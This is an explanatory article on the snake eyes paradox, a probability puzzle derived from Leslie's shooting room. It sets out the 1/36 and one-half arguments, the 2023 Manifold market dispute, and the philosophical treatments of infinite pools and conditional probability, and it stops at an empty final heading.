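# The Snake Eyes Paradox

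## The puzzle and where it came from

The snake eyes paradox is a puzzle in probability theory about a lethal dice game with ever larger groups of players. A player's risk of death is 1/36 according to one short, seemingly sound argument and at least one half according to another. The puzzle descends from the shooting room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Leslie published in 1992 in connection with the doomsday argument. According to the doomsday argument, our place in the order of human births makes early extinction more likely than we would otherwise think. Philosophers later debated the shooting room in journals, and in 2023 the snake eyes version became the subject of a long dispute on an online prediction market.

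### The game and the two arguments

Snake eyes is a roll of two ones with a pair of six-sided dice. The dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, and only one of them is snake eyes, so its probability, p, is 1/36.

The game in its present form comes from Daniel Reeves, a co-founder of the goal-tracking company Beeminder. An organiser assembles an unlimited pool of willing people and takes one of them to play. If the dice show anything but snake eyes, the player collects "a bajillion dollars". If they show snake eyes, snakes devour the player and the game stops. If the player survives, the organiser takes two new people, then four, then eight, doubling the group each round until a group dies. Each group shares one roll, so its members all survive or all die. *The Snake Eyes Paradox* (Reeves and Ivanhoe, 2023) adds that the dice are fair, the rolls are independent, the organiser is not adversarial,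 and each group is drawn uniformly at random from the people who have not yet played. It asks for the probability that Euclid, a member of the pool, dies, given that he is chosen in some round but does not learn which.

According to the one-roll argument, Euclid's chance of dying is 1/36, because his life depends on a single roll of fair dice whatever round he is in. Earlier rolls and the number of people in his group don't affect that roll.

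The frequency argument starts with a finished game. Because the groups double in size, the last group has one more member than all the earlier groups combined. The last group dies, so Euclid was a player in a game that killed more than half of its players.

| Round in which snake eyes comes up | Players in the whole game | Deaths | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 (100%) |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 (67%) |
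| 3 | 7 | 4 | 4/7 (57%) |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 8/15 (53%) |

In a game that ends in round n, the share is 2ⁿ⁻¹/(2ⁿ − 1), which falls towards one half as n grows but never reaches it. Weighting each possible length by its probability gives an average share of about 0.522.

Euclid wants to know whether he will probably live, and the two arguments give him opposite answers. *Snake Eyes Cross Examination* (Reeves and Ivanhoe, 2023) argues that one of them must therefore contain a flaw or rest on an unstated assumption. It rejects the reply that the arguments answer different questions, one about a roll and the other about a crowd.

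### Why the infinite pool causes trouble

Thirty-two rounds use about 4.3 billion people, and a thirty-third would bring the total to about 8.6 billion, more than the Earth's population. The chance of rolling 32 times without snake eyes is (35/36)³², so roughly 41 percent of games would run out of people. Because any finite pool could run out, the puzzle assumes an unlimited one, and most of the difficulty comes from that assumption.

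Euclid's question is about a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The probability of A given B is usually defined as the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. With one die, the chance of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. Euclid cannot die without playing, so the probability that he dies given that he plays is the probability that he dies divided by the probability that he plays. If he is one person in an infinite pool and is no more likely to play than anyone else, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 has no value.

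The question may still have an answer. In *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, Bartha and Hitchcock (1999) give the example of a dart that is equally likely to hit any point of a square board. The chance that it lands exactly on the horizontal line across the middle is zero. Yet if someone reports that it did land on that line, the chance that it hit the left half is clearly 1/2. One way to justify this answer is to replace the line with a thin band, compute the chance that a dart in the band hit the left half, and let the band shrink. For snake eyes, people disagree about what should take the place of the band.

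The dart also shows that an event with probability zero can still be possible, and the same is true of a game that never ends. The chance of avoiding snake eyes is about 6 percent for 100 rolls and less than one in a trillion for 1,000 rolls, and it falls towards zero as the number of rolls grows. The probability that snake eyes never comes up is therefore zero, but the dice could still land on double sixes for ever. In the comments on *Snake Eyes Paradox*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Reeves points out that any particular infinite sequence of coin flips has probability zero, yet each is a possible outcome. It is correct both to say that a coin will come up heads at some point and to list "tails for ever" among the possibilities. It matters a great deal whether one may leave out the endless game, in which infinitely many people play and all of them live.

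The fine print requires a uniform choice from the pool, meaning that everyone has the same chance of any given place in the queue. Standard probability theory has no such choice for infinitely many people. Suppose Euclid had the same chance, k, of being in each place. He must be somewhere in the queue, so these chances must add up to 1. If k is zero, they add up to zero. If k is positive, they add up to more than 1. For example, if k is one in a trillion, the chances for the first two trillion places already add up to 2. This proof uses countable additivity, which says that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Chances that shrink along the queue, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, obey this rule, but they favour the early places.

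One can give up either the rule or equal chances. As Bartha and Hitchcock recount, the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti gave up the rule, because he thought a rational person should be free to regard every ticket in an infinite lottery as equally likely to win. Much of the dispute over snake eyes goes back to this choice, although its participants did not always say so.

### From the shooting room to snake eyes

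In Leslie's version, from the article "Time and the Anthropic Principle", a person is thrust into a room and assured that 90 percent of those who enter will be shot. The person then learns that the shooting happens only if two dice come up double six on the first throw. The batches of people grow exponentially, so the 90 percent forecast comes true whenever double six finally appears. Leslie asked whether the person's panic should vanish on learning this. Leslie also required that the dice be unpredictable even to a being who knew everything about the state of the world, a condition that later versions mostly dropped. Leslie held that if the dice throws were fixed in advance, a person in the room should expect to die.

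Outside philosophy, the puzzle spread through a book that the programmer Hal Finney called "End of the Future", almost certainly Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996). That December, Finney's *Shooting room paradox* (1996) put the problem to the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists, in a version without the violence. Ten people enter a room, then a hundred, then a thousand, and the group that sees double six gets a reward. Finney sided with the frequency argument and said that a player should bet on double six. Brodie replied the same day in *RE: Shooting room paradox* (1996), comparing the growing groups to a gambler who multiplies the stake tenfold after each loss at roulette, which does not change the odds on the next spin. Brodie also offered to take Finney's bet. Five days later, the economist Robin Hanson reported a change of mind in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*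 (1996), saying the list had "effectively convinced" him that the answer was 1/36.

Brodie's offer is less decisive than it sounds. Against one player in one round, at even odds, Brodie would win 35 times in 36. Against every player in every round, with equal stakes from each, Brodie would be ahead until double six came up, and would then owe more than all the earlier winnings together. In 1997 William Eckhardt published a version in the *Journal of Philosophy* that relies on this feature, with the sides reversed. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, a paper from the University of Memphis, reproduces the passage, in which each player bets, say, $100 that the house will not roll double six. The bet is highly favourable to the player, yet the house can truthfully announce beforehand that at least 90 percent of all players will lose.

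Bartha and Hitchcock gave the puzzle its fullest philosophical treatment two years later. They credit the original formulation to Leslie but use tidier group sizes of 1, 9, 90, 900 and so on. The total number of players then reaches 10, 100 and 1,000, and exactly nine tenths of them die in any game that ends after the first round. Bartha and Hitchcock also separated an easy puzzle from a hard one. The easy puzzle is that 90 percent of players die even though each faced a risk of 1/36. This is surprising but poses no real problem, because the game stops as soon as a group dies, and such a stopping rule makes the observed frequency differ from the underlying chance. They note that something similar can happen in drug trials when doctors must continue a treatment that seems to help and stop one that does not.

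The hard puzzle is what people should believe. George enters the room and thinks his risk is 1/36. His mother, Tracy, hears that he played and that the game is over, and for her 0.9 seems reasonable. Their disagreement is strange because both knew from the start that the game would end with probability one. The player and his mother proved more memorable than the mathematics that followed, and Euclid has a worried mother too. *The Shooting Room*, a January 2013 item on the curiosities website Futility Closet, retells the story in a few lines and ends by asking what the mother knows that the player does not.

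The version in which snake eyes is fatal has a different origin. In the book *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a Dice Room, in which a madman kidnaps ten people and rolls two dice. If they show snake eyes, he murders the people; otherwise he lets them go, kidnaps ten times as many, and rolls again. In 2015 Kevin Van Horn explained the metaphor on the blog Bayesium Analytics. The batches stand for generations of humanity, and the madman for everything that threatens to wipe it out. Van Horn then posted the analysis on LessWrong as *The Dice Room, Human Extinction, and Consistency of Bayesian Probability Theory* and asked for opinions. The post argues that the frequency argument fails when the pool of people is infinite. To get nine tenths, one has to assume that a person is ten times as likely to belong to each batch as to the batch before.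 Those probabilities would grow without limit, which is impossible because they must sum to 1. Some readers thought the post dismissed the argument too quickly. One objected that statisticians often represent ignorance with distributions that do not sum to 1 and get sensible results. Van Horn replied that this is legitimate only when the result is the limit of results from proper distributions.

Reeves's game keeps the snake eyes from Aaronson's version and goes back to starting with a single player. Each group is twice as large as the last, instead of ten times as large, so the same frequency argument gives an answer of about one half instead of nine tenths.

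### The Manifold market

Reeves put the question to traders on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on the outcome of questions that other users write. The market asked whether the probability of dying in the snake eyes paradox is 1/36. It was running by June 2023, when the LessWrong post analysed it. (The post dates Reeves's version to 2013, which must be a slip if it means the market, since Manifold did not yet exist.)

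Reeves clarified the market's terms as arguments came in. One clarification, quoted in the post, allowed traders to cap the game at N rounds, let everyone live if no snake eyes had come by then, and take the limit as N grows. This is the truncated game, which has a finite pool of players. The clarification did not produce agreement. The post used the cap, weighted each possible game length by its dice probability alone, and treated "you" as a random player within each game. This gave a figure above one half, and the post concluded that the market should resolve NO. A commenter used the same cap but divided the expected number of deaths by the expected number of players, and got exactly 1/36 for every pool size.

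By October there were two camps, Team YES and Team NO. Reeves had written the question and had a say in the outcome, but was also writing the case for YES with a trader who goes by Wamba Ivanhoe. This was awkward, and the parties turned to an outsider, a mathematician known as Lorxus, who Team YES says was hired to adjudicate. Lorxus asked Team YES eight good questions, including why the infinite game should behave like the limit of finite games, what exactly "chosen" means, and why the answer is not simply zero if nobody has a positive chance of being selected from an infinite pool.

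The most pointed question was about the cap. Team NO had objected that one of the market's clarifications was too underspecified to be coherent. Lorxus asked Team YES to assume that the objection was correct and to justify, without relying on the clarification, a truncated game in which the last group goes free rather than one in which it dies. Reeves and Ivanhoe answered that the original rules apply until there are no more people, so the last group goes free if it survives its roll. Killing that group regardless of its roll would add a rule, and the added rule would produce the deaths that Team NO was trying to explain.

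Team NO's case is preserved in Team YES's replies to a 27 October paper by a trader called Fintan. Fintan agreed that a player who knows which round they are in faces a risk of p, but argued that because an infinite pool never runs out, the game is certain to end in snake eyes, and half the players in the full game die. Fintan also correctly pointed out that Team YES's draft confused Euclid's place in the queue, which doesn't depend on the dice, with whether he is called, which does, because nobody is called after snake eyes. Reeves conceded that the exposition was muddled and rewrote the proof in terms of queue positions.

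The market resolved YES and had 200 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of Reeves's markets. The resolution settled a bet on a particular wording and its clarifications, but not whether those clarifications captured the puzzle that Leslie had posed. Reeves's other markets on the same listing suggest that the wording mattered a great deal. A ball-and-urn version, which also asked whether the answer is 1/36, resolved at 1 percent, in effect a NO. Another, on "Anthropic Snake Eyes", was still open, with traders putting the chance of a YES at 19 percent.

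## The case for 1/36

Euclid's question leads to 0/0 when the pool of people is infinite, but every probability is well defined when the pool is finite. The case for 1/36 therefore starts with a truncated game, in which everyone still alive goes free if the pool runs out before the dice come up snake eyes.

### A game with seven people

Seven people are enough for groups of one, two and four. The organiser follows the usual rules, and if the group of four survives its roll, the game ends because nobody is left to call. Euclid is equally likely to be in any of the seven places in the queue. Let q be 35/36, the chance that a roll is not snake eyes.

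The first group always plays. The group of two plays only if the first roll is harmless, which has probability q, and the group of four plays only if the first two rolls are harmless, which has probability q². The expected number of players, meaning the average over many games, is therefore 1 + 2q + 4q², or about 6.73. Any group that plays dies with probability p, so the expected number of deaths is p(1 + 2q + 4q²), or about 0.19. Dividing both figures by seven gives Euclid's chances of playing and of dying. His risk of death given that he plays is his chance of dying divided by his chance of playing, which is exactly p.

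One can check this by counting imagined games, one for each of the 36³ = 46,656 equally likely outcomes of three rolls of two dice.

| How the game ends | Games | Players | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake eyes in round 1 | 1,296 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Snake eyes in round 2 | 1,260 | 3,780 | 2,520 |
| Snake eyes in round 3 | 1,225 | 8,575 | 4,900 |
| Everyone survives | 42,875 | 300,125 | 0 |
| Total | 46,656 | 313,776 | 8,716 |

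Exactly 1/36 of the players die. The frequency argument is correct about the games that end in snake eyes, where 8,716 of 13,651 players die, or about 64 percent. But those games, which are 8.1 percent of all games, contain only about 4.4 percent of the players, because a game that ends early calls fewer people. So when Euclid learns that he is playing, he should lower his estimate of the chance that his game ends in snake eyes from 8.1 to 4.4 percent. His chance of dying is that 4.4 percent multiplied by the 64 percent, which is 1/36 again.

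The same kind of inference is uncontroversial in other settings. Ken Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* describes an experiment in which a coin toss decides how many people are picked from a large pool of subjects. Tails brings in a hundred times as many people as heads, so someone who learns only that they were picked should be 99 percent confident of tails.

### Counting people and counting games

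A contributor to *Deadly Sixes Game*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, simulated a version with groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and a limit on the number of rounds. The simulation gave two answers, depending on how the contributor averaged the results.

| Most rounds allowed | Average deaths | Average survivors | Total deaths ÷ total players | Average of each game's death share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
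| 1 | 0.0282 | 0.9718 | 0.028 | 0.0282 |
| 2 | 0.2896 | 10.4356 | 0.027 | 0.0513 |
| 3 | 2.9552 | 102.3750 | 0.028 | 0.0756 |
| 4 | 27.7942 | 996.1660 | 0.027 | 0.0986 |

Total deaths divided by total players stays close to 1/36 (about 0.028) whatever the limit. The fraction of each game's players who die, averaged over games, rises as the limit increases and would reach about 0.90 with no limit.

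*Deadly Sixes Game* also works through the two-round case by hand and finds the same split. In 1,296 typical games, the lone first player dies in 36, ten of eleven players die in 35, and nobody dies in 1,225. In total, 386 of 13,896 players die, which is exactly 1/36. The average share of players who die in each game is higher, about 0.052, because a game with one player counts as much as a game with eleven. The 36 games in which everyone dies account for more than half of that average, though they contain only 36 people.

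The count of people is the relevant one for Euclid because the organiser draws him from a pool, so a game that calls eleven people is eleven times as likely to include him as a game that calls one. The average of shares would apply to someone who first picked a game at random and then picked one of its players, which is roughly how the self-sampling assumption treats observers in the doomsday debate.

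The two averages differ only because the number of players depends on the dice. Reeves and Ivanhoe also considered a game that continues after snake eyes and kills only the groups that roll it. After n rounds, this game has always had 2ⁿ − 1 players, so both averages are exactly p, even though the groups still double.

### Larger pools

The calculation for seven people works for any number of rounds. With N rounds, the expected number of players is

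S = 1 + 2q + (2q)² + … + (2q)ᴺ⁻¹,

and the expected number of deaths is pS. Their ratio is p for every N, so the limit as the pool grows is also p.

It is less obvious what happens to the chance of snake eyes. A game that ends in round i has 2ⁱ − 1 players and occurs with probability pqⁱ⁻¹. Adding up these players over all N rounds and dividing by S gives the chance that snake eyes comes up, given that Euclid plays. The 2ⁱ terms add up to 2pS, and the −1 terms add up to −(1 − qᴺ), which leaves

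P(snake eyes | chosen) = 2p − (1 − qᴺ)/S.

Since 2q is 35/18, which is greater than 1, S grows without limit, while 1 − qᴺ never exceeds 1. The fraction therefore approaches 0, and the probability approaches 2p, or 1/18. As Reeves and Ivanhoe point out, this leaves a probability of 17/18 that everyone survives, even though someone who knows nothing about Euclid would be almost certain that the game ends in snake eyes.

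| Most rounds possible | Chance of snake eyes | The same, given that Euclid plays | Chance that he dies, given that he plays and snake eyes comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1% | 4.4% | 63.8% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 5.5% | 50.3% |
| 32 | 59.4% | 5.6% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 94.0% | 5.6% | 50.0% |

The 17/18 looks less strange given where in the queue a chosen player is likely to be. The last group contains about half the pool, the group before it about a quarter, and so on. In a large pool, a player who gets called therefore has a 17/35 chance of being in the last group and a 93 percent chance of being in one of the last four. By then, nearly all the rolls that could have ended the game have already come up safe. The game gets through all 100 rounds only 6 percent of the time, but when it does, it calls the entire pool, and the players in those games make up 94 percent of all the people who ever play.

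The effect is stronger with tenfold growth. Bartha and Hitchcock found that the chance of a safe game, given that George plays, approaches 157/162, or about 97 percent. Multiplying the remaining 5/162 by nine tenths, the share of players who die in a game that ends in double six, gives 1/36.

Reeves and Ivanhoe warn against concluding that Euclid, once called, should expect the game to go on forever. If he knew his round, the chance of snake eyes on that roll or a later one would approach 1 as the pool grew. They prefer to say that for any fixed N, a chosen player should be 17/18 confident that the game lasts more than N rounds. That isn't quite right, because if N stays fixed while the pool grows, the chance that Euclid's game ends within N rounds falls to zero, and his confidence should rise to 1. 17/18 is the chance that a chosen player's game gets through all the rounds its pool allows,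 however large the pool.

### The step that fails

Van Horn had traced the frequency argument's error to the same place eight years before the market. *Conditional Probability and the Dice Room Murders* (2015) takes Aaronson's Dice Room and assumes a population that exactly fills n batches. With n = 300, the madman gets snake eyes before running out of people with a probability of about 0.9998. Van Horn found three claims hidden in the two arguments:

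1. If you are in a particular batch and the madman kidnaps it, the chance that he murders that batch is 1/36.
2. If he murders at some step and you were kidnapped at some point, the chance that you were in the murdered batch is about 9/10.
3. If you are kidnapped, it is still almost certain that he eventually murders somebody.

Claim 1 alone gives 1/36, because it holds for every batch. Claims 2 and 3 together give 9/10, so the three cannot all be true. Van Horn verified the first two and rejected the third. A murder at step 290 of 300 would end the kidnapping after only about one person in ten billion had been taken, so a kidnapped person can practically rule it out. The same is true of a murder at any step except the last few. Given that you are kidnapped, the chance of an eventual murder is about 10/9 × 1/36, which is Bartha and Hitchcock's 5/162.

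Treating 0.9998 as certain is a mistake here because the remaining 0.0002 covers 35 in every 36 of the games in which the madman takes everyone. Being kidnapped is such strong evidence for a game of that size that it outweighs the rarity of such games. The mistake is easy to make because learning something that was already certain cannot change any probability, and 0.9998 looks close enough to certain.

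### What happens when the people run out

All of this assumes that the game can run out of people, and Team NO objected that the game in the puzzle never does. A LessWrong commenter on *Snake Eyes Paradox* praised the finite calculation but added that there is no paradox once players can run out.

The objection has some force, because an answer that is the same for every finite pool need not hold for an infinite one. The explanation of the 17/18 relies on Euclid being near the end of the queue, and an infinite queue has no end. In 1996 Finney calculated that, for a player chosen at random, the expected number of people in the room is infinite, although every group is finite.

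The risk also depends on how the game is cut off. Suppose that the last group the pool can supply dies by rule, without a roll. With seven people, Euclid's risk given that he plays is then about 57 percent. As the pool grows, the risk falls towards one half, which is the frequency argument's answer. Both versions are finite games, and in both the chance of reaching the cut-off shrinks to zero as the pool grows, but the limit is 1/2 under this rule and 1/36 in the other version.

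In the second version, however, the added rule causes most of the deaths, as Reeves and Ivanhoe told Lorxus. In a very large pool, a chosen player has a 1/70 chance of dying from the dice and a 34/70 chance of dying from the rule, so the rule causes 34 of every 35 deaths. In the puzzle, players die only from the dice, which is a good reason to prefer the first version.

A third option is to discard the games without snake eyes. Nobody then dies without a roll, and the risk still approaches one half. Reeves and Ivanhoe call this cherry-picking, since it keeps only 1/18 of the cases in which Euclid plays. He could discard the rest only if he knew that the game ended in snake eyes. Team NO answers that in the infinite game he does know this, with probability one. The finite games cannot settle whether that certainty still holds once he learns that he is playing.

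If the dice are changed so that each group dies with probability 3/4, the totals are definite without a cut-off. The pool is still infinite and the groups still double, but the games are so short that the average number of players is two. The average number of deaths is 1.5, so the ratio of deaths to players is 3/4, the probability of a fatal roll. This is consistent with the fact that at least half the players still die in every game. With doubling groups, the conflict appears only when the probability of a fatal roll is below one half, and the average number of players is then infinite. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* proves the corresponding result for tenfold growth and concludes that the infinite average creates the paradox.

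### A proof without a cut-off

Bartha and Hitchcock, and later Reeves and Ivanhoe, also proved the answer for the endless game directly. They keep the infinite pool but no longer assume that Euclid is equally likely to have any place in the queue. Instead, he assigns a prior probability to each place before the game. This prior must be countably additive, so its probabilities add up to 1, and his place must be independent of the dice.

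Let πₙ be the probability that Euclid's place puts him in the group for round n, if the game lasts that long. He gets to play only if the first n − 1 rolls are harmless, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹. So

P(chosen) = π₁ + π₂q + π₃q² + …

To die in round n, he must reach that round and then see snake eyes, so each term gains a factor of p. Hence P(death) = p × P(chosen). Since P(chosen) is now greater than zero, dividing by it gives P(death | chosen) = p. The πs cancel, so the result is the same for every prior of this kind. Countable additivity also justifies the step from "the risk is p in each round" to "the risk is p overall", which can fail without it.

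Such a prior has to favour early places. Because the probabilities add up to 1, there must be some point in the queue that Euclid is 99 percent sure to come before, even though infinitely many places come after it. That point can be as far along as he likes. Reeves and Ivanhoe suggest a one in a million chance of being first, with each later place 99.9999 percent as likely as the one before. Replacing the million with a larger number brings the prior closer to uniform, and the answer is still p.

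Under this prior, the frequency argument holds only for short games. If the game ends in round 5, the first 31 places are almost equally likely, and Euclid's chance of having been in the fatal group is 16/31, as the argument predicts. If it ends in round 20, the chance is about 37 percent. If it ends in round 23, the chance is 1.5 percent, because the fatal group occupies places from about four million to eight million, where Euclid is unlikely to be. More than half of all games last longer than 23 rounds. Euclid should therefore expect to have died if the game was short and to have lived if it was long. His chance of having died, averaged over all game lengths and weighted by how probable each is given that he played, is 1/36.

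The proof without a cut-off gives 1/36, as the truncated game does, but in it the frequency argument fails for a different reason. Van Horn noticed this within days and replaced his first post with a second, *Doomsday and the Dice Room Murders* (2015). With an unbounded population and a proper prior, being kidnapped has a positive probability, so an eventual murder remains certain given the kidnapping, which Van Horn had earlier denied. The error is the claim that a kidnapped person has a 9/10 chance of being in the murdered batch no matter when the murder happens. That chance must fall towards zero for late murders.

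They also differ on what the player's mother should believe. In the truncated game, news that snake eyes came up raises her estimate from 1/36 to one half or more. Under a countably additive prior, the same news does not change her estimate, and Bartha and Hitchcock conclude that Tracy should share George's 1/36 even after the game is over.

That is hard to accept, because it depends entirely on her belief that her son was probably near the front of the queue. Bartha and Hitchcock themselves found this belief troubling, since neither George nor Tracy knows anything about the order and the executioner might well choose victims at random. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* develops this worry into a betting argument. People in the pool have the same evidence, so presumably they should all have the same prior. If each gives a probability of 1/1,000 to being first, each should regard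 it as fair to win $999 if first and lose $1 otherwise. But if 10,000 of them take the bet, at most one can win, so together they are certain to lose at least $9,000.

The betting argument counts against the prior that everyone is supposed to share, but it does not provide a shared prior under which Euclid's risk differs from 1/36. Bartha and Hitchcock built a second model that keeps the chances equal by using infinitely small probabilities. In that model the player's risk is still 1/36, but his mother's estimate is different.

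## The case for one half or more once the game is over

George's mother, Tracy, can make the frequency argument better than George can, because she knows that he played and then hears that the game has ended. A finite number of people therefore entered the room, and 90 percent of them are dead, or all of them if double six came up on the first roll. If George was equally likely to be any of those people, Tracy should put the probability that he died at 0.9. People reason the same way about other disasters. If a mother reads that a shipwreck killed nine tenths of the passengers, and knows only that her son was aboard, she should be about 90 percent confident that he died.

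Reeves and Ivanhoe included both the mother's question and the question about Euclid's risk in their own statement of the puzzle. But when Fintan proposed reasoning from a finished game, Reeves objected that the puzzle would have had to specify this. In the same reply, Reeves called it bizarre that this should need specifying, since both teams agreed that snake eyes would come up eventually.

### Averaging over games

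Team NO's figure for the doubling game is the average share of players who die, with each game length weighted by its probability:

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ⁻¹/(2ⁿ − 1) ≈ 0.5219.

In a game of n rounds, the share exceeds one half by ½ × 1/(2ⁿ − 1), which shrinks quickly as n grows. When each game length is weighted by its probability, games of one round add 0.0139 to the half, games of two rounds add 0.0045, and all longer games together add 0.0035.

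The LessWrong thread *Snake Eyes Paradox* contains two rougher estimates. The post's guess was 19/36 (0.528), which is one half plus 1/36. This is too high because a first-round death raises the share who die from one half to one, which adds only half of 1/36. A commenter revised the figure to 37/72 (0.514) by assuming that everyone dies in 1/36 of games and exactly half die in the rest. This is too low because the share is always above one half, for example 2/3 in games that end in the second round and 4/7 in the third.

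Ivanhoe objected to the weights because the first term of the series gives a one-round game its full probability, as if Euclid were certain to be the one person in it.

The probability that a game is still running after n rounds is (35/36)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. But such a game has 2ⁿ − 1 survivors, and that number multiplied by the probability grows without limit. Leaving those survivors out raises the ratio of average deaths to average players from 1/36 to one half. Reeves and Ivanhoe accused Team NO of treating zero times infinity as zero.

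That is less of a blunder than it sounds, because the standard theory of integration uses the same convention, so an event with probability zero adds nothing to an average. But Team NO's ratio is still undefined, because average deaths and average players are both infinite even without the endless game.

### Before the roll or after the game

Some commenters on *Snake Eyes Paradox* accepted both answers and said the right one depends on when people learn who was picked. One imagined a croupier who picks a group, tells its members, and then rolls. Those players face a risk of 1/36. If the croupier instead picks and rolls in secret, and tells all the players together after snake eyes comes up, each faces a risk of about one half. Another commenter made a similar distinction between a player with a slot in tomorrow's game and someone who hears that a friend took part in a past one.

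This is correct with a finite pool. The secretive croupier says nothing unless snake eyes comes up, so players who hear the news can rule out the games in which everyone survives. In the infinite game, snake eyes comes up with probability one and the same people eventually hear the news under both procedures, so the later announcement can change the answer only if the ending was somehow in doubt.

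The thread also contains a version of the problem without a mother. The post had replaced the players with snakes that a deity creates in doubling batches. A batch gets red eyes if the dice show snake eyes and blue eyes otherwise. One reply imagined a snake that has no eye colour yet and makes a friend. The two snakes have had exactly the same experiences, but it seems that each should give itself a 1/36 chance of red eyes and the other a 1/2 chance.

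### Equal chances in an infinite queue

Bartha and Hitchcock found a way to keep both George's 1/36 and Tracy's 0.9. They use infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. The branch of mathematics called nonstandard analysis has rigorous rules for these numbers and for infinitely large whole numbers. Bartha and Hitchcock choose an infinitely large whole number, m, and give George a 1/m chance of being in each place in the queue. This avoids the usual proof against equal chances, because 1/m is greater than zero, but adding it to itself any ordinary number of times gives a total below one millionth.

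They then repeat the calculation for the truncated game with an infinitely large number of rounds. The algebra is the same as for a finite game, except that they round each result to the nearest ordinary real number at the end. The results match those for a large finite pool. George's risk is 5/162 × 9/10, or 1/36, before anyone knows about the ending, and 9/10 afterwards.

The original game has no infinitely numbered rounds, so Bartha and Hitchcock remove them in two further steps. "George plays" then has no positive probability, a problem they handle much as they did for the dart that lands exactly on a line. They cut the game off at some infinitely large round, which replaces the event with a nearby one that has a positive probability. Every such cut-off gives the same answers, apart from infinitesimal differences.

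In this model, Tracy is right to take the news of the ending seriously. Before she hears anything about George, she is certain that the game will end. When she learns that he played, her confidence drops to about 3 percent, because a game that ends would almost certainly not have included him. The news that the game did end then surprises her and raises her estimate of his risk about 32-fold, from 1/36 to 0.9. Bartha and Hitchcock see a wider use for this kind of reasoning. Under the usual rule for updating beliefs, people can never become less certain of something they were certain of, but they can if they learn an event that had no positive probability.

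They also use the model to answer Leslie, who thought a player should expect to die if the dice throws were fixed in advance. In their view, George cannot infer from this alone that the game will end, because an endless run of harmless throws could also have been fixed. His risk is 0.9 only if he knows the game ends.

### Rounds and lengths

This model gives up countable additivity. Given that George plays, the probability that the game ends in any particular round is zero, yet the probability that it ends in some round is 5/162.

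Conglomerability also fails. Under this rule, a claim that has the same probability in every case of an exhaustive list has that probability overall. The table below shows why the rule fails here. It sorts the players in the first three rounds of 46,656 typical games of the doubling version by the round they play in and by when their game ends.

| | Players in round 1 | Players in round 2 | Players in round 3 | Share of the game's players who die |
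|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ends in round 1 | 1,296 (all die) | – | – | 100% |
| Game ends in round 2 | 1,260 | 2,520 (all die) | – | 67% |
| Game ends in round 3 | 1,225 | 2,450 | 4,900 (all die) | 57% |
| Game ends later | 42,875 | 85,750 | 171,500 | 50–53%, depending on length |
| All players in the round | 46,656 | 90,720 | 176,400 | |
| Share of the round's players who die | 1/36 | 1/36 | 1/36 | |

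In every column, 1/36 of the players die, but in every game that ends, at least half do. With a finite number of people, both could not be true, because adding by columns and by rows would have to give the same totals. Here the columns continue forever and the average number of players is infinite, so there is no overall death rate that both methods would have to match.

Tracy faces the same problem after the news, with nine tenths in place of one half. If she learned which round George played in, she would put his risk at 1/36, whatever the round. If she learned how long the game lasted, she would put it at nine tenths or more, whatever the length. George played in some round and the game had some length, so the rule applies to both. No estimate can be both 1/36 and at least nine tenths, so any estimate she gives breaks the rule for the rounds, the lengths or both.

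Bartha and Hitchcock's answer of 0.9 breaks it for the list of rounds. Suppose Tracy can phone the organiser and ask which round George is in. Any answer would lower her estimate from 0.9 to 1/36. She knows this before she calls, so it is hard to see why she needs the call to lower her estimate. Similarly, George thinks the game will probably never end, but he would be certain that it will end if he knew his round.

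A countably additive prior avoids the conflict, because under it George's risk is not at least 0.9 for every length.

### The next roll and the debriefing

The mathematician Randall McCutcheon raises further objections in *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, a preprint dated September 2018. Seven journals rejected earlier versions, and McCutcheon has stopped developing it, but the calculations are short and easy to check.

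One objection concerns the last group to survive. In a game that ends after three or more rounds, 9 percent of the players were in the group just before the fatal one, so on Bartha and Hitchcock's figures, George's chance of being in that group is 5/162 × 9/100, or 1/360. But he is in that group if his own roll is harmless and the next is double six, and the probability of those two rolls is 35/36 × 1/36, or 35/1296, which is almost ten times as high. Their figures also imply that if George's group survives, he should think the next group's risk is only 1/350. Bartha and Hitchcock defend George's 1/36 on the grounds that beliefs should match known chances, so they would need to explain why this principle applies to his own roll but not to the next one.

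In a large truncated game, 1/360 would be correct, because George would have about a 90 percent chance of being in the last group the pool could supply, in which case there would be no next roll. In the endless game there is always another group to call. The infinitesimal model seems to keep the effect of a last possible group even though the endless game has none, which makes McCutcheon's objection very hard to answer.

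*Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* also adds a debriefing to Eckhardt's betting version. Each player bets alone and learns the result only at the debriefing, which all the players attend. A player who gives losing a probability of 1/36 during the bet and at least 0.9 at the debriefing violates Reflection, the principle that people who know what they will reasonably believe later should believe it already. Such a player can lose money, because they would pay $97 for a ticket worth $100 if the bet wins, then sell it for $10 at the debriefing before hearing the result.

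Bartha and Hitchcock can reply that George doesn't expect a debriefing, because he assigns a probability of 157/162 to the game never ending. McCutcheon considers this reply no better, since the dice will end the game with probability one.

Speeding up the game doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that the first round takes half an hour and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Tracy watches George go in, sleeps for an hour, and wakes up knowing that no rolls remain. But a game with infinitely many rounds would also fit into that hour. On Bartha and Hitchcock's figures, her estimate should still be 1/36 when she wakes up and rise only when she hears that somebody died.

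A countably additive prior satisfies Reflection, and McCutcheon shows that the player's average estimate at the debriefing is then exactly 1/36. But a large group that shares such a prior can be offered bets on which it is certain to lose overall. McCutcheon considers this as damaging as a certain loss for one person, because the members should regard one another as peers. This objection is weaker than the one about the next roll, since no individual is certain to lose.

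### The Brutal Room

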